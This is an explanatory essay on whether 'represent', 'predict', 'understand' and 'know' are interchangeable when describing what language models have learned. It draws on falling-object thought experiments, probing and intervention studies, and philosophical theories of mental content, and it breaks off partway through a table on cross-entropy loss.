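# Whether representation, prediction and understanding mean the same thing when we describe what a model knows

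## What it would take for these words to be interchangeable

People use several verbs to describe what an artificial intelligence model has learned. They write that a language model, a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece, *represents* the position on a chessboard, *predicts* the next move, *understands* the game or *knows* the rules. Each verb has its own standards. Neuroscientists and computer scientists speak of representation, statisticians of prediction, and philosophers have argued about knowledge and understanding since Plato. If the verbs mean the same thing, showing that one applies to a model shows that they all do. Otherwise, a writer who switches from one to another makes a further claim, which may need its own evidence.

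*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary programs that take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP uses a table of distances that someone recorded by dropping things and timing them. EQUATION computes the distance d = ½gt² without any stored observations, where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. On one assessment, LOOK-UP gives the right answer for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%.

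The formula loses because it leaves out the air. Suppose that LOOK-UP's entries come from a ball that air resistance holds to a top speed of 40 metres per second. The usual equation for drag then gives these distances:

| Time | How far the ball falls | LOOK-UP returns | EQUATION returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 4.9 m |
| 2 s | 18.9 m | 18.9 m | 19.6 m |
| 3 s | 40.6 m | 40.6 m | 44.1 m |
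| 4 s | 68.3 m | 68.3 m | 78.4 m |
| 2.5 s | 28.9 m | no entry | 30.6 m |

The programs give the same answer at one second. At four seconds, the formula overshoots by ten metres, while the table is exactly right. At two and a half seconds, the formula is off by less than two metres, and the table has no entry.

Which program is better depends on whether we are judging prediction or representation. LOOK-UP predicts better on this assessment, since its answers match the facts more often, but EQUATION is the one that represents the law of fall. Its formula includes gravity and explicitly gives distance as a function of time, so anyone can see that doubling the time quadruples the distance. In LOOK-UP that dependence is at best implicit, spread across unconnected entries.

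People who agree on all of this can still disagree about which program better "understands falling". Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two fictional scientists, neither of whom is mistaken about the programs. Dr Benchmark holds that success on the assessment is at least part of understanding, and so ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode treats the score as indirect evidence of what goes on inside a program, and ranks EQUATION higher because of its structure.

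The percentages also apply to only one assessment. If a test uses only times in the table and objects that friction barely affects, the two programs can give identical answers. On times missing from the table, only EQUATION succeeds. Someone who agrees with Dr Benchmark that performance is what counts can therefore side with Dr Decode about EQUATION, as long as performance includes new cases.

### Looking inside a language model

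Anyone can read the two programs and see which is the table and which is the formula. We can inspect every number in a language model, but we can't see from reading them whether it uses a table or a formula.

The model handles text as *tokens*, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which it replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each number into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The arithmetic is determined by adjustable numbers called *weights*, and a large model has billions of them. During *training*, an algorithm runs through an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly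 adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that came next in the text. Developers usually train the model further so that it follows instructions and produces answers that human raters prefer.

The weights stay fixed after training. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes while processing an input, and they change with every input. EQUATION has a rough counterpart of each. The ½ and the 9.8 are always there, like weights, while t² gets a value only when someone supplies a time, such as 9 for three seconds.

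Researchers have two main ways to find out how activations relate to the world. One is the *probe*, a small and usually linear classifier. The researcher records activations for many inputs with known answers, fits a weighted sum of those activations that separates the answers, and tests it on inputs not used in the fitting. If it works, the information is *decodable*. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that Bürger and colleagues built in 2024 for Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. After some preparatory steps, the probe classified statements as true or false with 94% accuracy from the model's twelfth-layer activations.

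Keller and Eisenmann conclude that the model itself determines in its early to middle layers whether a statement is true, even when it then gives a wrong answer. That conclusion goes further than the 94% supports. As Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*, linear decoding measures how far information is present in an accessible form. It cannot show that the information affects behaviour, because a probe may pick up something that the rest of the network does not use.

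To find out whether the network *uses* the information, researchers use an *intervention*, in which they change an activation on purpose and check whether the output changes as expected. This is easy in EQUATION. If the time is three seconds and we overwrite the intermediate value 9 with 16, the program returns 78.4 metres, the distance for four seconds. It is much harder in a language model. Keller and Eisenmann report a case in which Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and traced two steps in its activations, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. If the model relies on the "Texas" pattern, overwriting it with the California pattern should produce Sacramento. If the answer remains Austin, the pattern may not affect the answer, or the network may have a second route to it.

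### Three tests for exchanging two verbs

Two verbs are interchangeable if a writer can swap one for the other without changing what readers are entitled to believe. This test covers only the verb, not names in the reported content, because someone can know that the morning star is bright without knowing that Venus, the same planet, is bright.

Two of these verbs are not interchangeable if one can be true of a system while the other is false. LOOK-UP predicts how far the ball falls in three seconds but does not represent the law. If EQUATION had a fault that made it compute the right distance and then print a random number, it would still represent the law, but its predictions would be worthless. Chen and colleagues describe a similar case in humans, a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. Many of us would hesitate to say that this person understands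 the law.

Two terms can apply to all the same things and still differ in meaning, so we can show that these words differ without finding a real system that fits one and not another. The standard example comes from Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1953). "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are perhaps true of exactly the same animals, yet nobody would define one as the other. Quine also considered a stricter test, which adds the word "necessarily". *Necessarily, all and only bachelors are unmarried men* sounds true, and *Quine on the analytic/synthetic distinction* explains why. *Necessarily, all and only creatures with a heart are creatures with a kidney* does not sound true, because we can describe an animal with a heart and no kidney.

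Quine himself distrusted this check because he thought nobody could make sense of "necessarily" here without already relying on the idea of truth by meaning, which he wanted to question. His doubt matters most when someone finds no counterexample and concludes that two words must mean the same, and less when a counterexample is as easy to specify as LOOK-UP.

However, "predicts the distance" and "represents the law" differ in their objects as well as their verbs, so the contrast between them may come entirely from the objects. On the loosest usage that Baker and colleagues describe, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents it. LOOK-UP's entry for three seconds therefore represents a distance, but LOOK-UP has no representation of how distance depends on time. Chen and colleagues ask anyone who claims that a system understands something to specify both the system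 and the thing. Claims about prediction and representation need to be just as specific, or we will mistake a difference in what is predicted or represented for a difference between predicting and representing.

**Does the same evidence establish both?** The score of 83% establishes how well LOOK-UP predicted on that assessment. It is only indirect evidence about the law of fall, and here it is misleading because the program with the higher score is the one without the law. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that validity belongs to the claim someone draws from a test, not to the test alone, so one exam can be good evidence for a narrow claim and poor evidence for a broad one. Their policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, reduces this to what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

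When we compare two verbs, the most important property of a test is what psychologists call *discriminant validity*, the ability to tell distinct properties apart. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies this requirement to tests of AI systems. A test that asks only about tabulated times can't distinguish predicting from representing the law, since both programs can pass it. Adding a question about two and a half seconds helps a good deal but isn't conclusive, because a program with a longer table would pass that too.

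Evidence from inside a system can support "represents" more strongly than it supports "knows". Suppose researchers find a statement encoded in an animal's brain, in a form that the rest of the brain could use. According to Baker and colleagues, this partly supports the claim that the animal knows the statement, but philosophical accounts of knowledge generally require something more, such as a justification.

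**Do both verbs support the same further conclusions?** We can't conclude anything about two and a half seconds, or about the Moon, from LOOK-UP's correct predictions at one, two, three and four seconds. If a program computes with the law, we have reason to expect it to work in other cases too. With 9.8 replaced by the Moon's 1.62, EQUATION returns 7.3 metres for three seconds without any new observations, and the error from drag is negligible because the Moon has almost no air.

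The choice of word can also affect decisions. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI psychiatrist with the power to prescribe drugs for anxiety. Doctors and regulators could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether to allow the system, because they disagree about whether those results amount to understanding anxiety. The argument then depends on the choice of verb, and a reader who wants to know what the system did has to look at the results.

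Words that fail the possible-system test may still apply to the same systems in practice. A vet who hears a heartbeat can count on the animal having kidneys. Similarly, researchers might find that every network that predicts chess moves well also represents the board. That would be a valuable discovery about networks, because they could then treat good prediction as a sign of representation. But the words would still differ in meaning, so any argument from prediction to representation would need the discovery as a premise.

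Such a premise may hold for one population and fail for another. American lawyers must pass the bar exam before they can practise, and examiners take a high score as a sign of legal understanding. Law students who score well plausibly also know the law, have relevant experience and can deal with new cases. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored in the top tenth but had no experience of legal work. Chen and colleagues note that its score might not reflect the ability to generalize that the exam measures in people.

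### The grammar of the four verbs

Some of the differences are visible in ordinary English. The table calls a verb *factive* if a sentence with it can be true only when what follows the verb is true. Spector and Egré (2015), in *A Uniform Semantics for Embedded Interrogatives*, call a verb veridical if the sentence entails what follows, and factive if the sentence presupposes it. A presupposition normally survives negation. For example, "Sue doesn't know that it is raining" still suggests that it is raining.

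| Verb | Factive? | Comes in degrees? | "that …" | "why …" | Plain object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| represents | No | Accuracy and detail do | Yes, mostly in technical writing | No | Yes ("represents the board") |
| predicts | No, but some uses suggest truth | Accuracy does | Yes | Hardly ever; "whether" and "who" are common | Yes ("predicts rain") |
| understands | Usually; disputed for whole subjects | Yes, with "why" or an object | Rare, and often a hedge | Yes | Yes ("understands falling") |
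| knows | Yes, with "that" | Not with "that"; yes with "why" | Yes | Yes | Yes, often meaning acquaintance |

Linguists dispute some of these common judgments. Tonhauser and Degen (2020) report in *Which predicates are factive?* that linguists have no consensus on which verbs are factive, or even on which properties define the class.

The clearest difference is between "predict" and "know." Spector and Egré observe that we can say meteorologists predict every day whether it will rain and are often wrong. The sentence contradicts itself if "know" replaces "predict." *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) states the underlying rule that if someone knows whether it will rain, and it will, then that person knows that it will rain. The inference fails with "predicts" because the person may have predicted a dry day.

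Still, saying that someone didn't predict an event can suggest that the event happened. Most people who hear "Mary didn't predict that she would be pregnant" assume that she became pregnant. Likewise, a report that a model failed to predict that a bank would collapse suggests that the bank did collapse. The verb doesn't require a mind, since a linguistic theory can predict a fact, as Spector and Egré note. "The model predicts" therefore commits a writer to much less than "the model knows".

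"Understands" is harder to classify. Baumberger (2011), in *Types of understanding*, calls it a verb of success, meaning that anyone who understands something has it more or less right. He exempts the hedging use, as when someone unsure says "I understand that you are angry with me". He also separates understanding a theory from using it to understand the world. A chemist can understand phlogiston theory, the abandoned theory that burning releases a substance, but cannot use it to understand burning.

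EQUATION is an awkward case for that view. Its formula ignores air, so it is false of the ball in the table, yet Dr Decode credits the program with the deeper understanding of falling objects. Some philosophers take idealizations of this kind, such as frictionless planes, as proof that understanding does not require truth. Their opponents reply that an idealization helps only through its accurate parts. EQUATION fits this reply fairly well, since it gets the role of gravity right and the missing air explains only its errors.

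Differences of degree also make these words hard to interchange. Baumberger remarks that it hardly makes sense to say that I know better than you that it is raining, but that one person can certainly know better than another why the planet has warmed. Understanding a subject also comes in degrees. *Explicating objectual understanding* measures it by how well someone can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts and how well justified the person's commitment to it is, with a threshold for saying outright that the person understands. Readers of a headline that a model "understands physics" learn only that someone thinks the model is over the threshold. They don't learn where the writer put the threshold or how far past it the model got.

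Two words are not necessarily interchangeable just because swapping them leaves a sentence grammatical. Baumberger notes that "knows" can replace "understands" in most sentences without producing nonsense, but the meaning may change. For example, someone can know a person without understanding her.

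## What it takes for a model to represent something

A program that separates photographs of faces from other photographs must have some internal state that differs between the two. Many computer scientists call that state a representation of a face. Many philosophers first want to know whether the program uses the state and whether the state could be wrong about a photograph. The two groups can agree on every activation and still disagree about whether the program represents faces.

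Baker and colleagues trace such disagreements to four properties that an internal state can have. In a rat looking for food in a maze, a brain state *carries information* about the texture of the walls if it varies with that texture. The information is *useful* if it bears on the rat's goals. Texture would help a rat trying to climb out, but not one following the corridors. The information is in a *usable format* if another part of the brain could read it without much further work. The brain *uses* the state if the state affects later processing or the rat's behavior.

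A state can have some of these properties without the others. The signals that leave the retina contain enough information to tell a cup from a shoe, which we often need to do. But no weighted sum of those signals separates cups from shoes, so the brain has to rework them first. Conversely, wall texture could be easy to read from a rat's brain but of no use to the rat.

Baker and colleagues use the four properties to describe three levels at which researchers apply the word "representation". They do not rank the levels, because each suits a different kind of research.

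| Level | What makes a state a representation | What researchers can do with it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | It varies with something, and not by accident | Study and compare activations without debating which are "real" representations | Error, and a single answer to what the state is about |
| 2. Usability | Its information is relevant to a goal, in a readable format, or both | Explain how a system could do a task | Whether the system does the task that way |
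| 3. Use | It affects behaviour or later processing | Explain how the system does the task, and trace its mistakes | Information that may matter later but has no effect yet |

Level 1 is common in machine learning, and it is so broad that your heart rate represents your excitement and green leaves represent past sunshine. It also makes it hard to see why a network needs layers. No calculation on a picture can add information about what the picture shows, and most lose some, so by this measure the raw pixels are at least as good as anything computed from them. At Level 2, later layers can be better because they put the information into a form that a simple reader can pick up. The researcher has to decide how simple that reader should be. Baker and colleagues compare the retina to an encrypted file, which we could say represents its original contents only for someone who has the key.

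### How a state can be wrong

A belief, a map or a photograph caption can be false. Level 1 has no room for this, and the usual measure of information shows why. The measure is *mutual information*, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines as

I(X; R) = H(X) − H(X | R).

Here X is the fact of interest, R is the internal state, and H is uncertainty in bits. If X is whether a photograph contains a face, and half of the photographs do, H(X) is 1 bit. If R is on for 90% of the faces and off for 90% of the other photographs, someone who can see R has 0.47 bits of uncertainty left, so the mutual information between R and X is 0.53 bits. If the pattern is reversed, so that R is off for 90% of the faces and on for 90% of the rest, the mutual information is still 0.53 bits, because anyone who knows about the reversal can undo it. Mutual information therefore doesn't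 distinguish a state that is usually right from one that is usually wrong.

Baker and colleagues give the example of a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. At first she reaches to the left for things on her right. We would naturally say that her visual system misrepresents where they are, even though it carries as much information about their positions as anyone else's.

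Level 2 allows for error by adding a goal. People often see faces in electric sockets. Suppose a brain region that responds to faces responds in exactly the same way to sockets. At Level 1, the region correctly represents something like "a face or a socket". If we assume its job is to help us recognise other people, its response to a socket is a mistake. But whether it is a mistake now depends on the job we assigned, and Level 2 gives us no way to settle a dispute about that job.

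At Level 3, researchers start from an actual mistake and look for its cause. If a robot's hand closes on nothing, they look for an internal state that had the effect it would have had if an object were there. Sometimes they will find that the state was fine but the system misused it. The brain of the person in the prism glasses, for example, may have good information about where the cup is but turn it into the wrong movement. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, uses a map of Lisbon to separate misuse from misrepresentation. Someone who tries to get around Brussels with it will get lost, but that doesn't make it an inaccurate map of Brussels.

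### What fixes the content

A state can be false only if something makes it about one thing and not another. Philosophers have proposed several answers.

Fred Dretske based his account of representation on information, such as the information smoke carries about fire or a thermometer carries about temperature. In his strict sense, carrying information is factive: nothing can carry the information that there is a fire unless there is one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that if a state had to carry the information that *p* whenever it represented that *p*, it could never misrepresent. Dretske therefore held that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A state can fail to perform that function, and when it does, it misrepresents.

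Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander also rely on functions, which they derive from past selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives Neander's definition for parts of organisms. A part's function is roughly whatever parts of that type did for an animal's ancestors that led natural selection to favour the genes behind them. A pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Similarly, if you glimpse some windblown paper and take it for a cat, your brain has applied a state with the content *cat* to a piece of paper.

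Millikan argues that what a representation means depends on how its receivers respond to it. *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates this with monkeys' alarm calls. A call is true in the circumstances in which the other monkeys' response would help them survive. If they respond by running up trees, for example, the call plausibly means that there is a predator on the ground.

Selection does not always determine precisely what a state represents. A frog will flick its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past. The habit was selected because most of those things were nutritious flies, which is a reason to think that the frog's visual state means *food* and that a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake. But Baker and colleagues report that researchers have known about the relevant part of the frog's brain for decades and still debate whether it represents frog food or small moving objects.

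A third family of theories starts from resemblance. A map represents a city because the relations between points on the paper mirror the relations between places. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this idea to states inside a system. The internal states must pair with outside things so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. Rats, for example, have *place cells*, each most active in one location, and the cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other. Several models of how rats plan routes use this pattern of connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

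But correspondences are easy to find. Distances in the activity of a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore adds two requirements. The system's processing must respond to the internal relation, which rules out relations such as slight differences in colour between neurons. The system's success must also depend on how well the relation matches the outside structure, which rules out the match with the asteroids. Williams draws on the philosopher Shea, who treats both correlation and correspondence as relations that a system can exploit to perform some function. On that view, the three theories are partly complementary.

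### What a model can represent if it has only met text

Philosophers developed these theories largely for animals, which see things and move among them. A language model trained only on text has had no such contact with coconuts, even though the word "coconut" appears many times in its training data.

On an informational theory, to represent something is to carry information about it. A language model's states depend on words, and words depend on the world. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that, on this theory, language models face no special barrier to representing the world. Williams is more doubtful, because people constantly write about things that are absent, fictional or still to come, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. Even if the link between word and world is strong enough, it does not settle whether the model's state is about coconuts or about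 the word "coconut".

Selection theories require a history of selection, which training can provide. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and that hardly anyone has heard yet. A language model completes "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, but failed if its task is to name the capital.

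Williams decides between these tasks by looking at what the training rewarded. Next-token prediction rewards only a match with the text, so a model with no further training has done its task correctly when it answers "Warsaw". Human raters who look for honest answers favour true ones because they are true, so the same answer is a mistake for a model trained further on their ratings.

This has two problems. First, raters reward what they believe, so raters who had not heard about Kraków would also have approved of "Warsaw". Second, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the selection process must not depend on minds that already represent things, because the theory would then explain content by assuming it. Human ratings do depend on such minds, so any content they give a model may be borrowed from the raters, as the content of a printed sentence is borrowed from its writer.

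Structural theories are the easiest to test. Williams describes a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues gave colour words to BERT, an early language model, and to two similar models. Words for similar colours produced somewhat similar activations. The models may represent how colours resemble each other. But people also use words like "turquoise" and "navy" in patterns that mirror the colours, and the activations may match those patterns instead.

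Williams suggests separating the two explanations with cases in which the facts and the word statistics differ. For example, texts may well mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the true pairs of countries and capitals or the most frequent pairs, and see which adjustment improves its performance more. Even a model trained purely for prediction might rely on the true pairs. When continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography, for instance, it could start from the right capital and then shift to a wrong one.

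### What work the state has to do

William Ramsey, a philosopher of cognitive science, thinks that correlation and causal influence are not enough to make a state a representation. Anyone who calls it one should be able to explain what it does *as* a representation. Yetman cites his complaint that researchers now apply the word to essentially any causal step between a network's input and its output, an outlook Ramsey calls "utterly vacuous". When a visitor presses a doorbell, for example, the circuit closes and the bell rings. The closed circuit carries information about the button and causes the sound, but we can explain the device without saying that the circuit represents a visitor.

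The state's effect on behavior also has to depend on its content. Baker and colleagues observe that a stroke could change how a frog catches prey, and so could a scientist who made the frog hallucinate a worm by stimulating the right neurons. Only the hallucination makes the frog behave in a way that fits the content of its state.

Yetman proposes that a state represents a feature if it meets four conditions: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in the surroundings. A map of Toronto meets these conditions when someone uses it to navigate, but would not if its owner could only use it to mop up milk. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory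 that printed it, but it does not represent the ink, because the navigator's behaviour has nothing to do with ink.

These four conditions are much stricter than Level 1, but they may not exclude the doorbell. The bell rings reliably whether the visitor uses a thumb or an elbow, partly because of the circuit. Yetman describes representations, in contrast to reflexes, as stand-ins that a system processes over time to work out what to do. That description excludes the doorbell more clearly than the four conditions do.

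Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* sets out three criteria designed for experiments on language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input. The first two are close to Yetman's conditions, except that Harding ties each claim of representation to one task. Yetman objects that a representation should help explain performance on more than one task, just as a map of Toronto should help explain every trip across the city, not just the one from Union Station to the Eaton Centre.

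Harding and Yetman disagree more seriously about the third criterion. Harding includes it because correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman replies that neither explains anything on its own. A traveller with an accurate map will get lost if he always holds it the wrong way round, and a driver who stays on the highways will do perfectly well with a map that is wrong about everything else.

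Yetman's examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together. But we can only describe the examples by saying which map is accurate, so they presuppose that maps can be wrong. They also don't affect another argument for the criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that for a state to mean *cat*, and not *cat or dog*, applying it to a dog must count as an error. If a state could not be wrong about anything, it would be hard to say what it was about.

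### Information that a probe can read and the network does not use

Probes test for information in a readable format, which belongs to Level 2, but their scores can mislead even at that level. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, point out that a probe that seems to detect grammatical categories may be detecting particular words instead, since many words almost always belong to one category. In a speech model they studied, probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but this difference doesn't show that the speaker's identity does more to shape the activations.

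Several experiments have compared what a probe can read with what changes the output. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in images that contained between one and ten of them, and it learned to do so without error. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the whole image, and the network bases its answer on that token.

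Huang and Chang fitted probes that predicted the total from a single token at each of the network's 12 layers. They also used *activation patching*, which means running the network on two images, copying some activations from one run into the other, and checking whether the answer changes. In one pair, the first image had a square and a rectangle and the second had only the square.

| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the total? | Does copying the token change the answer? |
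|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Object | Final | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

The most surprising result is that copying the square's middle-layer token from the first run into the second changed the answer from one to two, although the square was the same in both images. The general pattern held across 20 pairs of images.

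Part of the final-layer result follows from the design of the network. A standard vision transformer computes its answer from the CLS token alone, so an object's token can't affect the answer after the tokens have exchanged information for the last time. A researcher with only the probe scores could still have concluded that the network stores its count in the final-layer object tokens. The middle-layer tokens clearly affect the answer, but it may not be right to say that they represent the total. In a test with four objects, copying the tokens of the rectangle and any two squares never restored the answer to four.

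A language model can also give a wrong answer while a probe finds the right one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, prompts that set a first key to "apple" and a second key to "banana", with 256 tokens of filler after each. Each prompt then asked for the first key's value. The model answered correctly 20% of the time. On the trials where it chose the wrong word from about 50 candidates, a probe on the final layer picked the right word 73.9% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing.

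That was the best of four settings. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy fell to 0.390. On a harder task, in which the prompt changes one key's value several times and asks for the first value, accuracy was 0.354 with the shorter filler and 0.124 with the longer.

Karim and colleagues conclude that the answer is present but not used, though it may be more accurate to say that something else outweighed it. The model calculates its scores for the next token from the final-layer activations, so a probe could succeed there just because the right word came a close second. In that case the information did affect the scores, but not enough. The researchers also found that late attention layers, which move information between tokens, helped to restore the right word, while late feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, worked against it. The failure therefore looks more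 like misuse of the information than misrepresentation. The model can do the task in easier conditions: it got 0 of 400 questions right with 1,024 tokens of filler, but 399 when the researchers repeated the correct pairing every 128 tokens.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tracked readability and causal effect through the training of Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Xun tested six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages each. At the earliest of these stages, step 1,000 of 143,000, probes could already read the target variable almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.990 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

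Xun then pushed the activations along the direction that the probe reads, and compared the effect with equal pushes in random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage, the push had no detectable effect on the answer. In four, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the right answer less likely. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and the benefit was gone by step 16,000.

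Most of the representations never became causal, although the paper's subtitle describes them as becoming readable "before they become causal". The five exceptions are weak evidence, since about two of 48 comparisons would pass Xun's threshold by chance. The 43 null results are also limited, because the measurements were noisier for larger models and Xun pushed in only one direction at one place in each network. The best direction for reading a variable may not be the one the network relies on, so a model could be using the same information in another direction or at another place.

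### Interventions that changed the answer

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic published the best-known example of a pattern inside a model that affects its output. They trained a *sparse autoencoder* on the activations of the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few patterns, called features, from a very large set. One feature was active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of several languages, or included a picture of it. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model kept mentioning the bridge. When asked about its own physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

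The output changed in a way that fitted what the feature seemed to be about, whereas we would expect nonsense if the researchers had simply damaged the network. The model behaved as if the bridge were relevant when it wasn't, which makes this a good case of misrepresentation at Level 3. But a feature at ten times its maximum is far outside its normal range. The experiment shows that the network can respond to the feature, but it is weaker evidence of how the network answers an ordinary question about San Francisco.

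Williams discusses two interventions that stay closer to normal operation. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that when a model names the capital of Poland, certain layers add a particular list of numbers to the activations. Adding the same numbers when the model was about to name China produced "Beijing", and doing so when it was about to name Somalia produced "Mogadishu". The method often raised the right city's rank among the possible answers without making it the model's answer, and in 37% of cases it did nothing.

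In the other experiment, Chen, Gan and colleagues used probes to find the latitude and longitude of a city in a model's activations. When they moved the activations away from the city's true position, the model became much worse at naming the city's country. Williams finds this suggestive. To show that the model uses a map of the world, the researchers would also need to test whether disturbing a pattern of word statistics harms the model's answers just as much.

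Removing a feature is a better test of ordinary use than amplifying it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed features from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, which they had instructed to give false answers to true-or-false questions. They started from an existing probe for truth and used a sparse autoencoder to list the features closest to the probe's direction, then made a second list of the features that the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing features that were on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that were only on the first list changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals had not just broken it. Evidently a successful probe can draw on some features that the network uses and on many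 that hardly affect its answer.

### Is it too strict to require use?

Baker and colleagues describe someone who has memorised a sentence in a foreign language by its sound alone. At first the sentence does not help her follow a conversation, but as she learns the language, it begins to guide her replies. If a representation has to affect behaviour, the sentence became one only then, even though it had been in her memory all along. Similar cases occur in neural networks, because developers can retrain a model to do a new task with information that its activations already carry.

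This is a good objection to requiring a current effect on behaviour, but a weaker one to a rule based on whether the system *would* use the information, in a way that fits its content, in circumstances it can be expected to meet. The memorised sentence meets this rule if the person is learning the language. The object tokens at the very end of the counting network don't, because they couldn't affect the answer whatever the image. Retraining could change that, but if that were enough, nearly all information would count as represented.

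An intervention can fail even when the network uses the information, so researchers who require proof of use before they call something a representation will sometimes reject a real one.

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. Baker and colleagues point out that a scientist or an engineer can be the one who uses it. A security system could recognise people by their brain waves, whatever those waves do in the brain. Similarly, a developer who wants to monitor a model needs a probe that works reliably, and Xun's results suggest that a probe can detect information very well even where pushing along its direction has no effect. To change what the model does, though, the developer needs evidence that the model uses the information.

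### Is the broad sense harmless?

Machine-learning researchers can reply that "representation" is their technical term for a network's activations. This usage lets them ask which activations are more compact or easier to reuse without first settling a philosophical question. Baker and colleagues defend it, as long as authors make clear which sense they mean.

The broad sense of representation is too weak to answer critics who have suggested that language models work like enormous look-up tables. If every step between input and output is a representation, then language models have representations by definition, but so does LOOK-UP, the table of falling times. Yetman argues that language models have representations in the stricter sense, a conclusion that requires evidence about how they handle new cases.

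Readers also tend to take "representation" to mean more than it does in the broad sense. Baker and colleagues note that when neuroscientists show that some neurons respond to a stimulus and call the response a representation, people often take them to mean that the rest of the brain uses that response.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to prevent this. The hypothesis is that networks encode features as directions in their activations. The survey distinguishes the *formation* of a representation, x → emb(x), from its *use*, emb(x) → y, where x is the input, emb(x) the activations and y the output. It recommends that researchers state which of the two they are claiming, and for which model, layer, feature and set of data. The counting network's final object tokens meet the test for formation but not for use. Someone who knew only that they "represent the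 number of objects" might try to correct a wrong count by editing them, which wouldn't change the answer.

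## What is meant when a model is said to predict

A language model outputs a probability for every token that could come next, such as every token that could follow "Tomorrow, expect" in a newspaper's weather column. People call this output a prediction. They also use "predict" for the task that developers trained the model on, for a claim about what will happen, and for the computation inside the network that produces the output.

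| What "predicts" refers to | In the weather column | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Training raised the probability of the word that came next in old columns | Read the training code |
| Output | The model gives "rain" a probability of 0.9 | See what the columnist wrote |
| Forecast | The model tells a reader that it will rain tomorrow | Wait for tomorrow |
| Internal process | The network arrives at 0.9 by some route, perhaps by way of the season | Use probes and interventions |

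Saying that a model predicts can mean that it outputs probabilities, that it was trained to predict text, or that it forecasts events. One of these can be true without the others. A network with random weights outputs probabilities although nobody has trained it, and a meteorologist's program can forecast rain without handling any text.

### How training scores a prediction

In pretraining, the long first stage of training on ordinary text, the algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the *cross-entropy loss*. For a text of T tokens, this is

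L = −(1/T) Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token xₜ that actually came next, given the tokens before it. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum. One with a probability of ½ adds 1 bit, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Programmers usually take natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.

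Suppose two models have a vocabulary of only three words, Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne. In a set of school quizzes, half the pupils completed "The capital of Australia is" with Sydney, a quarter with Canberra and a quarter with Melbourne. One model, PUPIL, has learned these frequencies. The other, ATLAS, puts most of its probability on Canberra, the right answer.

| Next word | Share of quizzes | PUPIL's probability | PUPIL's loss | ATLAS's probability | ATLAS's loss |
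|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 3.32 |
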